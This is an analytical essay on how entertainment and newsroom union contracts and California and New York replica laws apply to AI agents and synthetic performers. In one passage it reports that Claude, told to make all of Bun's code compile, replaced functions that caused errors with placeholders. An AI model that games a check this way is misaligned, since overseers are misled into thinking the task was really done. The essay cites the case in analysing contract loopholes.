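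The writer could also object to the arrangement from the start. A company may not require a writer to use a program that generates literary material, and directing agents through comments looks a lot like using one.

Credit is a bigger problem. After a month of revisions, most scenes will contain both human and machine lines. If two writers on the film dispute the credit, a guild committee normally has 21 business days to decide. Under the WGA's 2023 memorandum, the studio must send the committee all available material "written by the participants" and all available source material. The agents' drafts fit neither category. The studio must also supply "all available information relative to the arbitration," which should cover the agents' logs, but only if the studio kept them.

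Without the logs, the committee might credit the wrong person. In the contract's example, AI dialogue that survives a writer's rewrite counts as that writer's contribution. If agents revised the script after one writer left and before another started, the agents' new lines could count toward either writer's share. The contract has no rule for this, and a committee couldn't apply one without knowing who or what added each line, and when.

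Software engineers routinely keep such records. Sumner's project left a dated history of 6,502 changes, some with notes crediting an AI reviewer with finding a bug. A studio could keep a similar history of a screenplay at little cost.

### A face nobody asked for

The producer asks for "a deckhand with a memorable face." An agent writes several hundred prompts, keeps the faces that a scoring program rates highest, and chooses one whose eyes viewers recognize as a particular actor's.

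The film contract's rule on facial features depends on the producer's intent and on a prompt that names both the actor and the feature. If an agent typed the actor's name and the word "eyes," the studio could say that no producer wrote the prompt. The payroll comparison rebuts that defense, but it doesn't prove that anyone at the studio intended the result. The union could argue that a producer who learns whose eyes they are and keeps the shot has adopted the agent's choice. That argument is fair, but it would extend a rule about the producer's intent when creating the face to a decision made afterward.

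If the agent never used a name, perhaps because it reached the eyes by trial and error, the studio has the stronger case under the text. Banning names from prompts might not help, because agents can satisfy an instruction in ways nobody intended. When Sumner told Claude to get all of Bun's code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders. Similarly, an agent barred from naming an actor could describe the actor instead. A complete record of the prompts would show whether a name was used, but it wouldn't help an actor who was never named.

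The digital replica rules work better here because they depend mainly on what appears on screen. If viewers would recognize the whole deckhand as a real actor, having software write the prompt doesn't remove the studio's duty to get consent.

If the deckhand doesn't resemble anyone, the rules on Synthetics apply only if the studio intended the figure to look human. The studio could hardly deny that intention for a deckhand it requested for a realistic film. It could more plausibly deny it for a passenger that an agent added at a window without being asked, at least until someone at the studio watched the scene and approved it.

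Agents could also change a Synthetic faster than the two sides can bargain over it. Bargaining and arbitration could take about a month by the union's estimate. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, speaking about AI in general, told TheWrap that the process allows "continued discussion in real time on real projects." On the ferry film, the agents could give the deckhand a new face every night, so by the end of the month the two sides could be arguing about a figure no longer in the film. They could avoid this by bargaining over the deckhand's role rather than a particular face. The value test already supports that approach, because it concerns the use of a Synthetic "in a human role."

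### Consent to scenes that keep changing

An actor who plays a ferry captain has agreed to be scanned. To use the replica in new scenes, the studio needs the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use." The studio writes, "The replica will play the captain in scenes that the production's AI system generates and revises until the film is complete."

The studio could argue that "reasonably" allows for what a producer can't yet know, and that the sentence identifies the film, the role and the method. It could also cite the video game contract, which lets a performer consent to a replica that generates its own dialogue. But that comparison helps the union more, because the video game contract requires companies to disclose real-time generation when they ask for consent, and the film contract has no equivalent. The studio would also struggle to argue that it "intends"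 a scene nobody has thought of yet.

An arbitrator would probably find the studio's sentence too vague. The studio would then have to describe what the captain does, keep the agents within that description, and ask the actor again before keeping any revision outside it. Nightly revisions would be much less convenient but still possible, because the agents could change the lighting, the pace or another character's lines.

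Nightly drafts also expose a gap in the 2026 rule on alterations. A studio can't rely on a later rewrite to show that altered footage is still "as scripted," but it might be able to rely on an earlier draft that the actor received before performing the scene.

Suppose a studio's AI agents have sent an actor 20 versions of a scene by the day of filming. In some, the captain rescues the first mate, and in others he lets the mate drown. The actor performs the rescue. The studio later alters the footage to show the drowning and says it had provided that script in time. The union would answer that "scripted" means the version the actor performed, and most arbitrators would probably agree. But the parties could easily have written that into the agreement and didn't, and a studio that can generate drafts so easily has a reason to send as many as it can.

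The definitions also leave unclear whether AI agents may use the replica library. Producers must limit access to "persons with a legitimate business need," according to the Association of Talent Agents, and the studios have agreed in other contracts that AI is not a person. On a literal reading, an AI agent that browses the library to cast a film breaks the rule. A studio would say the agent is only a tool of the producer who runs it, which is a natural reading. But the producer may not know which replicas the agent opened or copied, so a log of every access would matter more here than the definition of a person.

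### Can one model oversee another?

The human oversight clause comes from Politico's newsroom contract, so suppose the studio's parent company owns a news site with the same contract terms. AI agents there draft stories overnight, and other agents review them.

The publisher could make a good case that a person who runs a system like Sumner's oversees it better than a tired editor who skims 200 stories. Sumner gave the reviewing agents only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and told them to assume it was wrong. They found serious errors in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching mistakes, and when a mistake recurred, changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing each instance by hand.

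Review by a model still doesn't meet a requirement for human oversight on any ordinary reading of "human." An editor who supervises the reviewing agents without reading the stories comes closer to meeting it, but the Politico award suggests that this would also fail, because the arbitrator faulted the company for leaving the output unedited.

Journalism is also harder to test than code, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. Sumner ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, and accepted the new version only after it passed them all. Still, 19 known errors got through, and the team fixed them afterward. A publisher has no comparable tests to show whether a story attributes a vote to the right senator, and readers may act on a mistake before the publisher corrects it.

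A record of who opened and approved each story would settle many disputes over whether a person had reviewed it, but not disputes over how thorough the review had to be.

### When does a changing tool arrive?

Politico's contract requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces an AI tool that materially affects job duties. Suppose Politico installs an agent in January that only searches the archive, and the vendor updates it every week. After an update in June, the agent can also draft stories.

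The publisher would say that it introduced the tool in January. If every weekly update required 60 days' notice, eight or nine notice periods would be running at any time, and the union would soon stop reading the notices. The union would say that in June the publisher introduced a tool that drafts stories, whatever its name or installation date. The union's reading is better because the clause depends on job duties, but the publisher is right about an update that only makes the search faster. The clause contains no test for distinguishing these two kinds of update, so an arbitrator would have to infer one from the clause's purpose.

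Some changes won't involve a software update. Several times, Sumner changed what the agents did by editing their instructions, and in one case a single edit stopped the unwanted behavior within hours. An editor could give an agent part of a reporter's job by adding one sentence to its instructions. That change would show up in a record of the agent's tasks but not in a list of software versions.

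### Definitions that hold up

The directors' rules fail least when AI systems act as agents. Studios must assign directors' duties to a person, and an agent is not a person, however many steps it can complete. A DGA guide describes the director's function as contributing to all of a film's creative elements and helping to integrate them "into one dramatic and aesthetic whole." The planning agent on the ferry film does something close to this, so the guild could identify the duty that the studio took away.

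According to the guide, television directors must also give all notes to cast and crew directly. If the ferry project were an episode and a producer typed "make the captain angrier" to the agents, the guild could call this a note on a performance. A studio would reply that a replica is not a cast member and an agent is not crew. The rule's wording supports the studio, although the guild's argument fits its purpose better.

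These rules are weaker on how much work the director has to do. A director who quickly approves 40 generated scenes keeps the title and, at least on paper, the duty.

The writers' rule that AI can't be a writer also still applies when AI systems act as agents, because it covers traditional AI as well as GAI. Payments that depend on the finished work are also unaffected. A studio pays for a replica according to the days the actor would have worked, however many versions of the scene the agents generated. An advertiser owes a fixed payment when a synthetic performer appears beside a human principal performer, whoever wrote the prompt.

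The clauses most in need of repair depend on a human act during production, such as typing a name or introducing a tool. The parties could replace them with tests that an agent's involvement doesn't affect:

| Current test | Possible replacement | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software is "operational" or has a "specific function" | Material counts as GAI material if GAI generated it, whichever program requested it | Routine messages from a scheduling agent would count too |
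| Whether the company "furnished" text or the writer "used" GAI | The company is responsible for its agents; a writer uses GAI only by choosing to | The parties still need a rule for comments that agents act on |
| Whether a prompt contained a name and a facial feature | The studio needs consent if viewers can recognize the feature in the finished film | Some resemblances are accidental |
| Whether the description of a replica's use is "reasonably specific" | The consent lists what the character may do and say, and anything else needs new consent | An actor with little bargaining power may sign a very broad list |
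| Whether the footage remains "as scripted" | Only the version that the actor performed counts | Actors improvise, and scenes change on set |
| Whether there was "human oversight" | A named editor reads the full text before publication and can reject it | Careful reading is slow and expensive |
| Whether the employer "introduced" a tool | The employer gives notice before any system first performs a task that union members do | A vendor may add a function without warning |

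The replacement for the facial feature rule would be the hardest to negotiate. With thousands of working actors, almost any generated nose will resemble somebody's, and a studio shouldn't owe money for every coincidence. The parties could give the studio a short period to change the face after an actor complains, and require payment only if it keeps the face. Changing the face would be cheap during production but much more expensive after the film's release.

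Better definitions won't help much if nobody can establish what the agents did. A studio could agree to keep its agents' prompts, drafts and approvals until the grievance deadline has passed, and to let the union inspect them in a dispute. Jackson Lewis lists "the transparency needed to enforce contractual rights" among the broader concerns that now include AI, so unions may well ask for something like this. But the studio could also use these records to see how often a writer used AI, how long each page took and which suggestions the writer rejected. A union would therefore also want a rule that keeps managers from using the records to discipline or rank its members.

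The writers' current terms run until May 2030. The parties may be able to amend them sooner through a Contract Adjustment Committee mentioned in the 2023 memorandum, though the studios would presumably have to agree and may be in no hurry to do so. TheWrap reports that studios have always been reluctant to negotiate contract language for technology without an established history of use, and they could raise the same objection to terms on AI agents. Even without an amendment, the guild can use its twice-yearly meetings to ask each studio which jobs its AI agents do and what records it keeps of their work.

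## What can a private contract govern, and what needs a law?

A studio and a guild could agree to better terms for AI agents without a legislature's approval. Their negotiators also know the work, so they can write rules that few lawmakers would attempt. California and New York regulate digital replicas, but neither state requires producers to count and pay for the shooting days a replica replaced.

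Enforcement is also cheaper for the worker. A union actor who suspects a breach can take it to the union, which files the grievance and normally pays its share of the arbitration, while a nonunion actor with the same complaint has to find a lawyer. But arbitration can be slow. Politico's journalists waited 15 months from their first grievance to the award.

A law can take effect before a contract is due for renewal, which weakens the argument, also made by supporters of bargaining, that the parties revise their contracts every few years. California turned part of the actors' 2023 contract into a statute that took effect less than 13 months after members ratified the contract, when the contract still had 18 months to run.

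### Who is outside the contract?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unions represented about 11% of American employees in 2025, and about 7% of those in the private sector. In *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution argued that the writers' victory mattered for all workers, but that few of the workers most exposed to generative AI have a union.

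A contract can reach a little beyond the companies that signed it. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum, the film actors' rules on altering a performance apply whether the producer does the work "directly or through a third party," so a studio can't escape them by hiring an effects company. SAG-AFTRA also forbids its members to work for producers who haven't signed, which gives many producers a reason to sign. But that pressure depends on the producer needing actors, so it doesn't work on a company that generates its whole cast.

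Contracts offer even less protection against a developer that copies films from the internet to train a model, or a stranger who puts an actor's face in a fake video, because neither has an agreement with the union.

### Freelancers and antitrust law

Federal labor law protects bargaining by employees. But independent contractors who agree on a minimum price, or jointly refuse work until they get one, may be fixing prices under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court applied that rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

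Screenwriters have Article 72 and playwrights have nothing like it because studios usually employ screenwriters, while playwrights keep their copyrights and license their plays to theaters. In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court in New York held that playwrights were not employees and that their guild's standard agreement with producers probably violated antitrust law. A playwright who wants to keep a theater from rewriting a play with AI has to negotiate that alone. Book authors also negotiate individually. The Authors Guild, which is not a union, publishes a model clause against AI training, but each author has to persuade a publisher to accept it.

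The rule may be loosening. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race for the pay on offer, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about the price of their labor. The European Commission went further that year, issuing guidelines under which many self-employed people who work alone can bargain together without breaking EU competition law. An American illustrator or voice actor who isn't an employee still takes a legal risk by organizing a boycott over AI terms.

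### Damages, but no order to cut the scene

Under the replica section of the 2023 film contract, remedies "shall be limited to monetary damages." If the union proves that a studio used an actor's digital replica in a scene the actor never approved, the arbitrator can't order the studio to cut the scene or delete the replica. Politico's journalists got two AI products shut down, but through a settlement.

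For one day's work at the minimum rate, the actor's lost pay is $1,283. The actor could ask for more if the scene turned the clerk into a murderer and damaged the actor's reputation, but would have to prove the harm. Studios have a sensible reason to want this limit, since an order to withdraw a film just before release could cost far more than the scene was worth. But a studio that can predict the damages may decide that paying them is cheaper than asking for consent. The summary from the Association of Talent Agents describes no change to this limit in 2026.

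### What the union learns in private

Hollywood unions get much of their information about a studio's AI plans from twice-yearly meetings that are subject to confidentiality agreements. Meetings with the actors' union may also cover the studio's efforts to reduce bias in its use of AI.

Studios would be unlikely to discuss unannounced films with union officials without confidentiality, but it also keeps their plans from the people who could spot a breach. If a studio tells officials in March that it will test generated crowds, they may be unable to warn the background actors who arrive on set in June. The officials can still use the information to decide which productions to watch. The writers' guild can also request information under federal labor law, but it has to know roughly what to ask for to make a useful request.

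### No new terms until 2030

The 2026 memorandum signed by the WGA lets either side call for a new contract only between 90 and 60 days before the old one expires. For the writers, that period runs from January 31 to March 2, 2030.

The writers won their first AI terms partly because of timing. Their previous contract expired soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they were free to strike over AI. If it had run for four years instead of three, they could not have gone on strike until May 2024.

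Some of the actors' terms can develop before the next contract, because the union bargains over each proposed use of a synthetic performer. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that this process could "lay the groundwork for the next contract cycle." It helps only with subjects already in the contract. If a studio finds a use of AI that nobody mentioned in 2026, the union could do little before 2030 unless the studio agreed to talk, but a legislature could respond sooner.

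### How California reused the actors' test

In February 2024, two months after the actors ratified their contract, the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024) announced AB 2602, a California bill on digital replicas. Kalra said that union actors might now have contract safeguards against AI but that other performers did not. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill with the California Labor Federation.

An early version of California's AB 2602 would have struck down certain replica clauses that didn't "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses." The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The association called it "an effort to legislate a subject of collective bargaining," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2602* (2024). The committee proposed replacing the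 bill's strict test with the one in the actors' contract, which requires a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The Assembly passed the bill 62 to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) listed no opposition by July.

The studios could more easily accept a law that held other producers to a standard the studios had already agreed to. But the change also lowered the standard for performers without a union to argue about what "reasonably" means.

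The law took effect on January 1, 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause is unenforceable only if all of these are true:

- It lets a replica do work the person "would otherwise have performed in person."
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and those uses depart from the contract's terms or from the fundamental character of the original recording.
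- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed or initialed document, nor a union whose contract "expressly addresses uses of digital replicas."

Suppose four performers sign clauses that allow a replica to do new work in their place:

| Performer | Description of the use | Can the producer enforce the clause under AB 2602? |
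|---|---|---|
| Nonunion actor with no lawyer | "Simulated likeness, in perpetuity" | No |
| The same actor | Four numbered scenes | Yes |
| Nonunion actor whose lawyer negotiated clear terms | "Simulated likeness, in perpetuity" | Yes |
| Film actor under the SAG-AFTRA contract | "Simulated likeness, in perpetuity" | Yes, but the clause fails the union contract's own test |

Kalra's office said the bill would require "informed consent and proper representation." As enacted, either a specific description or proper representation is enough. The law also sets no minimum pay, so a producer can describe four scenes to an actor with no lawyer, pay nothing extra for the replica, and still have an enforceable clause.

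The statute treats a union as a safeguard, much like a lawyer. That makes sense if the union has bargained well, as in the last row of the table, but the statute doesn't set a standard for what the union contract must provide. If a weak union signed a contract that let the employer use replicas however it liked, the contract would still expressly address replicas, so the union's members would lose the statute's protection.

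However, the statute covers any "personal or professional services," not just acting. It could protect a call center worker whose employer wants to clone the worker's voice, or a journalist whose union contract covers AI but never mentions replicas.

A performer who successfully challenges a clause may still have trouble winning anything, because the statute removes the producer's contractual permission but sets no fine or fixed damages. The performer would need another claim, such as one under California's publicity law, which mainly covers products and advertising.

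The section also leaves unclear which work a person "would otherwise have performed." Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* concludes that the section "generally raises more questions than it answers." If a replica falls from an exploding plane, for example, a producer could argue that the actor would never have performed the fall in person.

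### New York's version

New York's law on replica contracts also took effect on January 1, 2025, and has the same basic structure. Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala point out in *New York’s Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* that a contract with only two of the three flaws remains valid.

California and New York treat old contracts differently. California's law applies to any new replica performance recorded since the start of 2025, even if the performer signed the contract years earlier. The Assembly committee thought this would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because few people who signed a generic clause about a "simulated" likeness would have expected it to make them obsolete. New York's law covers only contracts signed or modified on or after January 1, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (2023).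 A performer who signed a vague clause in 2019 may therefore be able to resist it under California's law but not under New York's.

New York also defines a replica more narrowly than California does. Its law covers only a copy that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness, while California's requires a "highly realistic" copy that is "readily identifiable" as the person. A cloned voice that everyone recognizes but that sounds slightly mechanical is more likely to fall outside New York's law than California's.

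New York legislators have already extended the idea to fashion modeling, another largely nonunion job. The state's Fashion Workers Act restricts making or using replicas of models without their express consent, according to 4As' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*.

### The dead and the invented

Laws can also bind people who never hired the performer. Under California's AB 1836, anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" an unauthorized replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording is liable for the greater of $10,000 or actual damages, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law has exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Since December 11, 2025, New York has required the consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's replica, according to Mondaq's *New York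 legislation requires disclosure on AI generated performers in advertising*.

The technology industry objected to the scope of AB 1836. CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024) argued that lawmakers should distinguish among the company that builds an AI system, the business that applies it and the person who uses it. The concern is fair because a developer may not know what a customer is making. But a union contract can't assign responsibility among those three unless they sign it.

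AB 1836 is also narrower than the actors' contract because it protects only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died. It would probably not help the family of a little-known background actor. The film contract requires someone's permission for that actor's replica, too.

New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising took effect on June 9, 2026. It requires a "conspicuous" disclosure if the advertiser actually knows that an advertisement contains one, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). The law's definition of a synthetic performer is close to the union's but also covers a generated figure with a human voice. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) says the law applies to any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, wherever the company is based.

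Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* lists exemptions for audio-only advertisements, for AI that only translates a human performer's speech, and for promoting a film or game in which the synthetic performer appears in a similar way. Advertisers face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Only the state can seek the penalty, and Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* notes that nobody yet knows how the state will count violations.

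Governor Kathy Hochul said the "simple, honest disclosure" protects consumers, according to News12 New York (2026). Viewers take no part in bargaining between a union and an advertiser, so protecting them is a natural subject for a law. The law does less for performers, because it doesn't require advertisers to pay for replacing an actor, which the commercials contract sometimes does. The label may still help the union enforce that contract, since anyone who sees it can tell that the advertiser may owe a payment.

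### Congress and the states

| Law or bill | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 | Limits vague replica clauses | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| New York replica contracts | Similar limits | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| California AB 1836 | Consent for replicas of the dead in films and recordings | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| New York replicas of the dead | Consent for commercial use | In force since December 11, 2025 |
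| New York synthetic performers | Disclosure in advertisements | In force since June 9, 2026 |
| Federal NO FAKES Act | A national right to control one's replica | A bill |

The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would let people sue those who make or distribute unauthorized replicas and would require online platforms to remove them after a complaint. It would also limit an adult's replica license to ten years and again require a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. Those licensing rules would not apply where a union contract addresses replicas. Congress would therefore give unions the same role that California did, and it too would set no standard for what they negotiate.

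Other federal proposals would weaken state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) dates Hochul's signing of New York's advertising law to December 11. On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's law took effect as planned.

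A general federal override of state AI laws would probably not affect union contracts, since they are private agreements that courts enforce under federal labor law. An actor who relies on California's AB 2602 could lose its protection, while one with a union contract would keep the protections in that contract. This is one of the better arguments for bargaining over AI even in a state with strong laws.

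### Should bargaining come first?

The studios have made two arguments that together leave workers little room to seek protections. In 2023 they argued that it was too early to bargain over AI. In 2024 the Motion Picture Association objected that California was legislating on a subject that belonged in bargaining. These positions can be consistent, because by 2024 the studios had an agreement to defend. But when the next technology arrives, studios could tell workers both that it is too new for a contract and that a law would interfere with bargaining.

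The MPA's objection is also weaker legally than politically. In *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a large plant closed, unless a contract already covered severance. States may set minimum terms on subjects that unions also bargain over, and AB 2602 makes a similar allowance for union contracts. But states can't order most private employers to bargain over automation, because federal law controls what those employers must negotiate.

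SAG-AFTRA has generally bargained first and then asked legislators to extend the result. Its chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland, supported California's AB 2602 because replica licensing needs "strong guardrails," according to Fenwick's *California’s New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness*. Extending the rules also helps union members because it reduces nonunion producers' advantage over signatories. Nonunion producers can still pay less, since the law sets no fee.

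On AI training, SAG-AFTRA has taken the opposite approach and waited for the courts. It told members in its FAQ on the 2023 deal that it could return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office "find training requires consent." In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. However, the first judge did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the second suggested that better evidence of market harm could change the result. Waiting was risky because a union has more bargaining power while the law is uncertain than after an unfavorable ruling.

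Unions sometimes bargain away a law's protection. In 2026 the writers' guild waived California's Workplace Know Your Rights Act for its members "to the full extent permitted by law." In return, companies promised to use their best efforts to give writers in the state a copy of the act's notice of workers' rights. The waiver does not concern AI, but a union could trade away a future AI statute in the same way if the legislature allowed it.

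Scholars disagree about how much to expect from bargaining. Valerio De Stefano's *"Negotiating the Algorithm"* (2018) argues that unions and employers should have a central role in governing workplace technology, because the law alone can't regulate the everyday power managers exercise through it. Germany's works councils come close to this idea, since a statute gives them a veto over monitoring systems and leaves the details to negotiation.

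In *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), Cynthia Estlund warns that obligations tied to employing people can give companies another reason to automate, and she proposes moving some of those obligations to public programs. The Las Vegas severance terms partly avoid this problem because the hotel owes the money when it replaces a worker with technology. Pension and health contributions don't avoid it, because a studio usually owes none when it generates a character without an actor.

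A law based on a union contract can fall behind when the contract changes. Film actors now have a contractual right to refuse dubbing by replica. AB 2602, which California's legislators copied from the union contract, probably gives nonunion actors no such right, because a faithful translation may not change the "fundamental character" of the performance. Legislators would have to amend the statute to add it.
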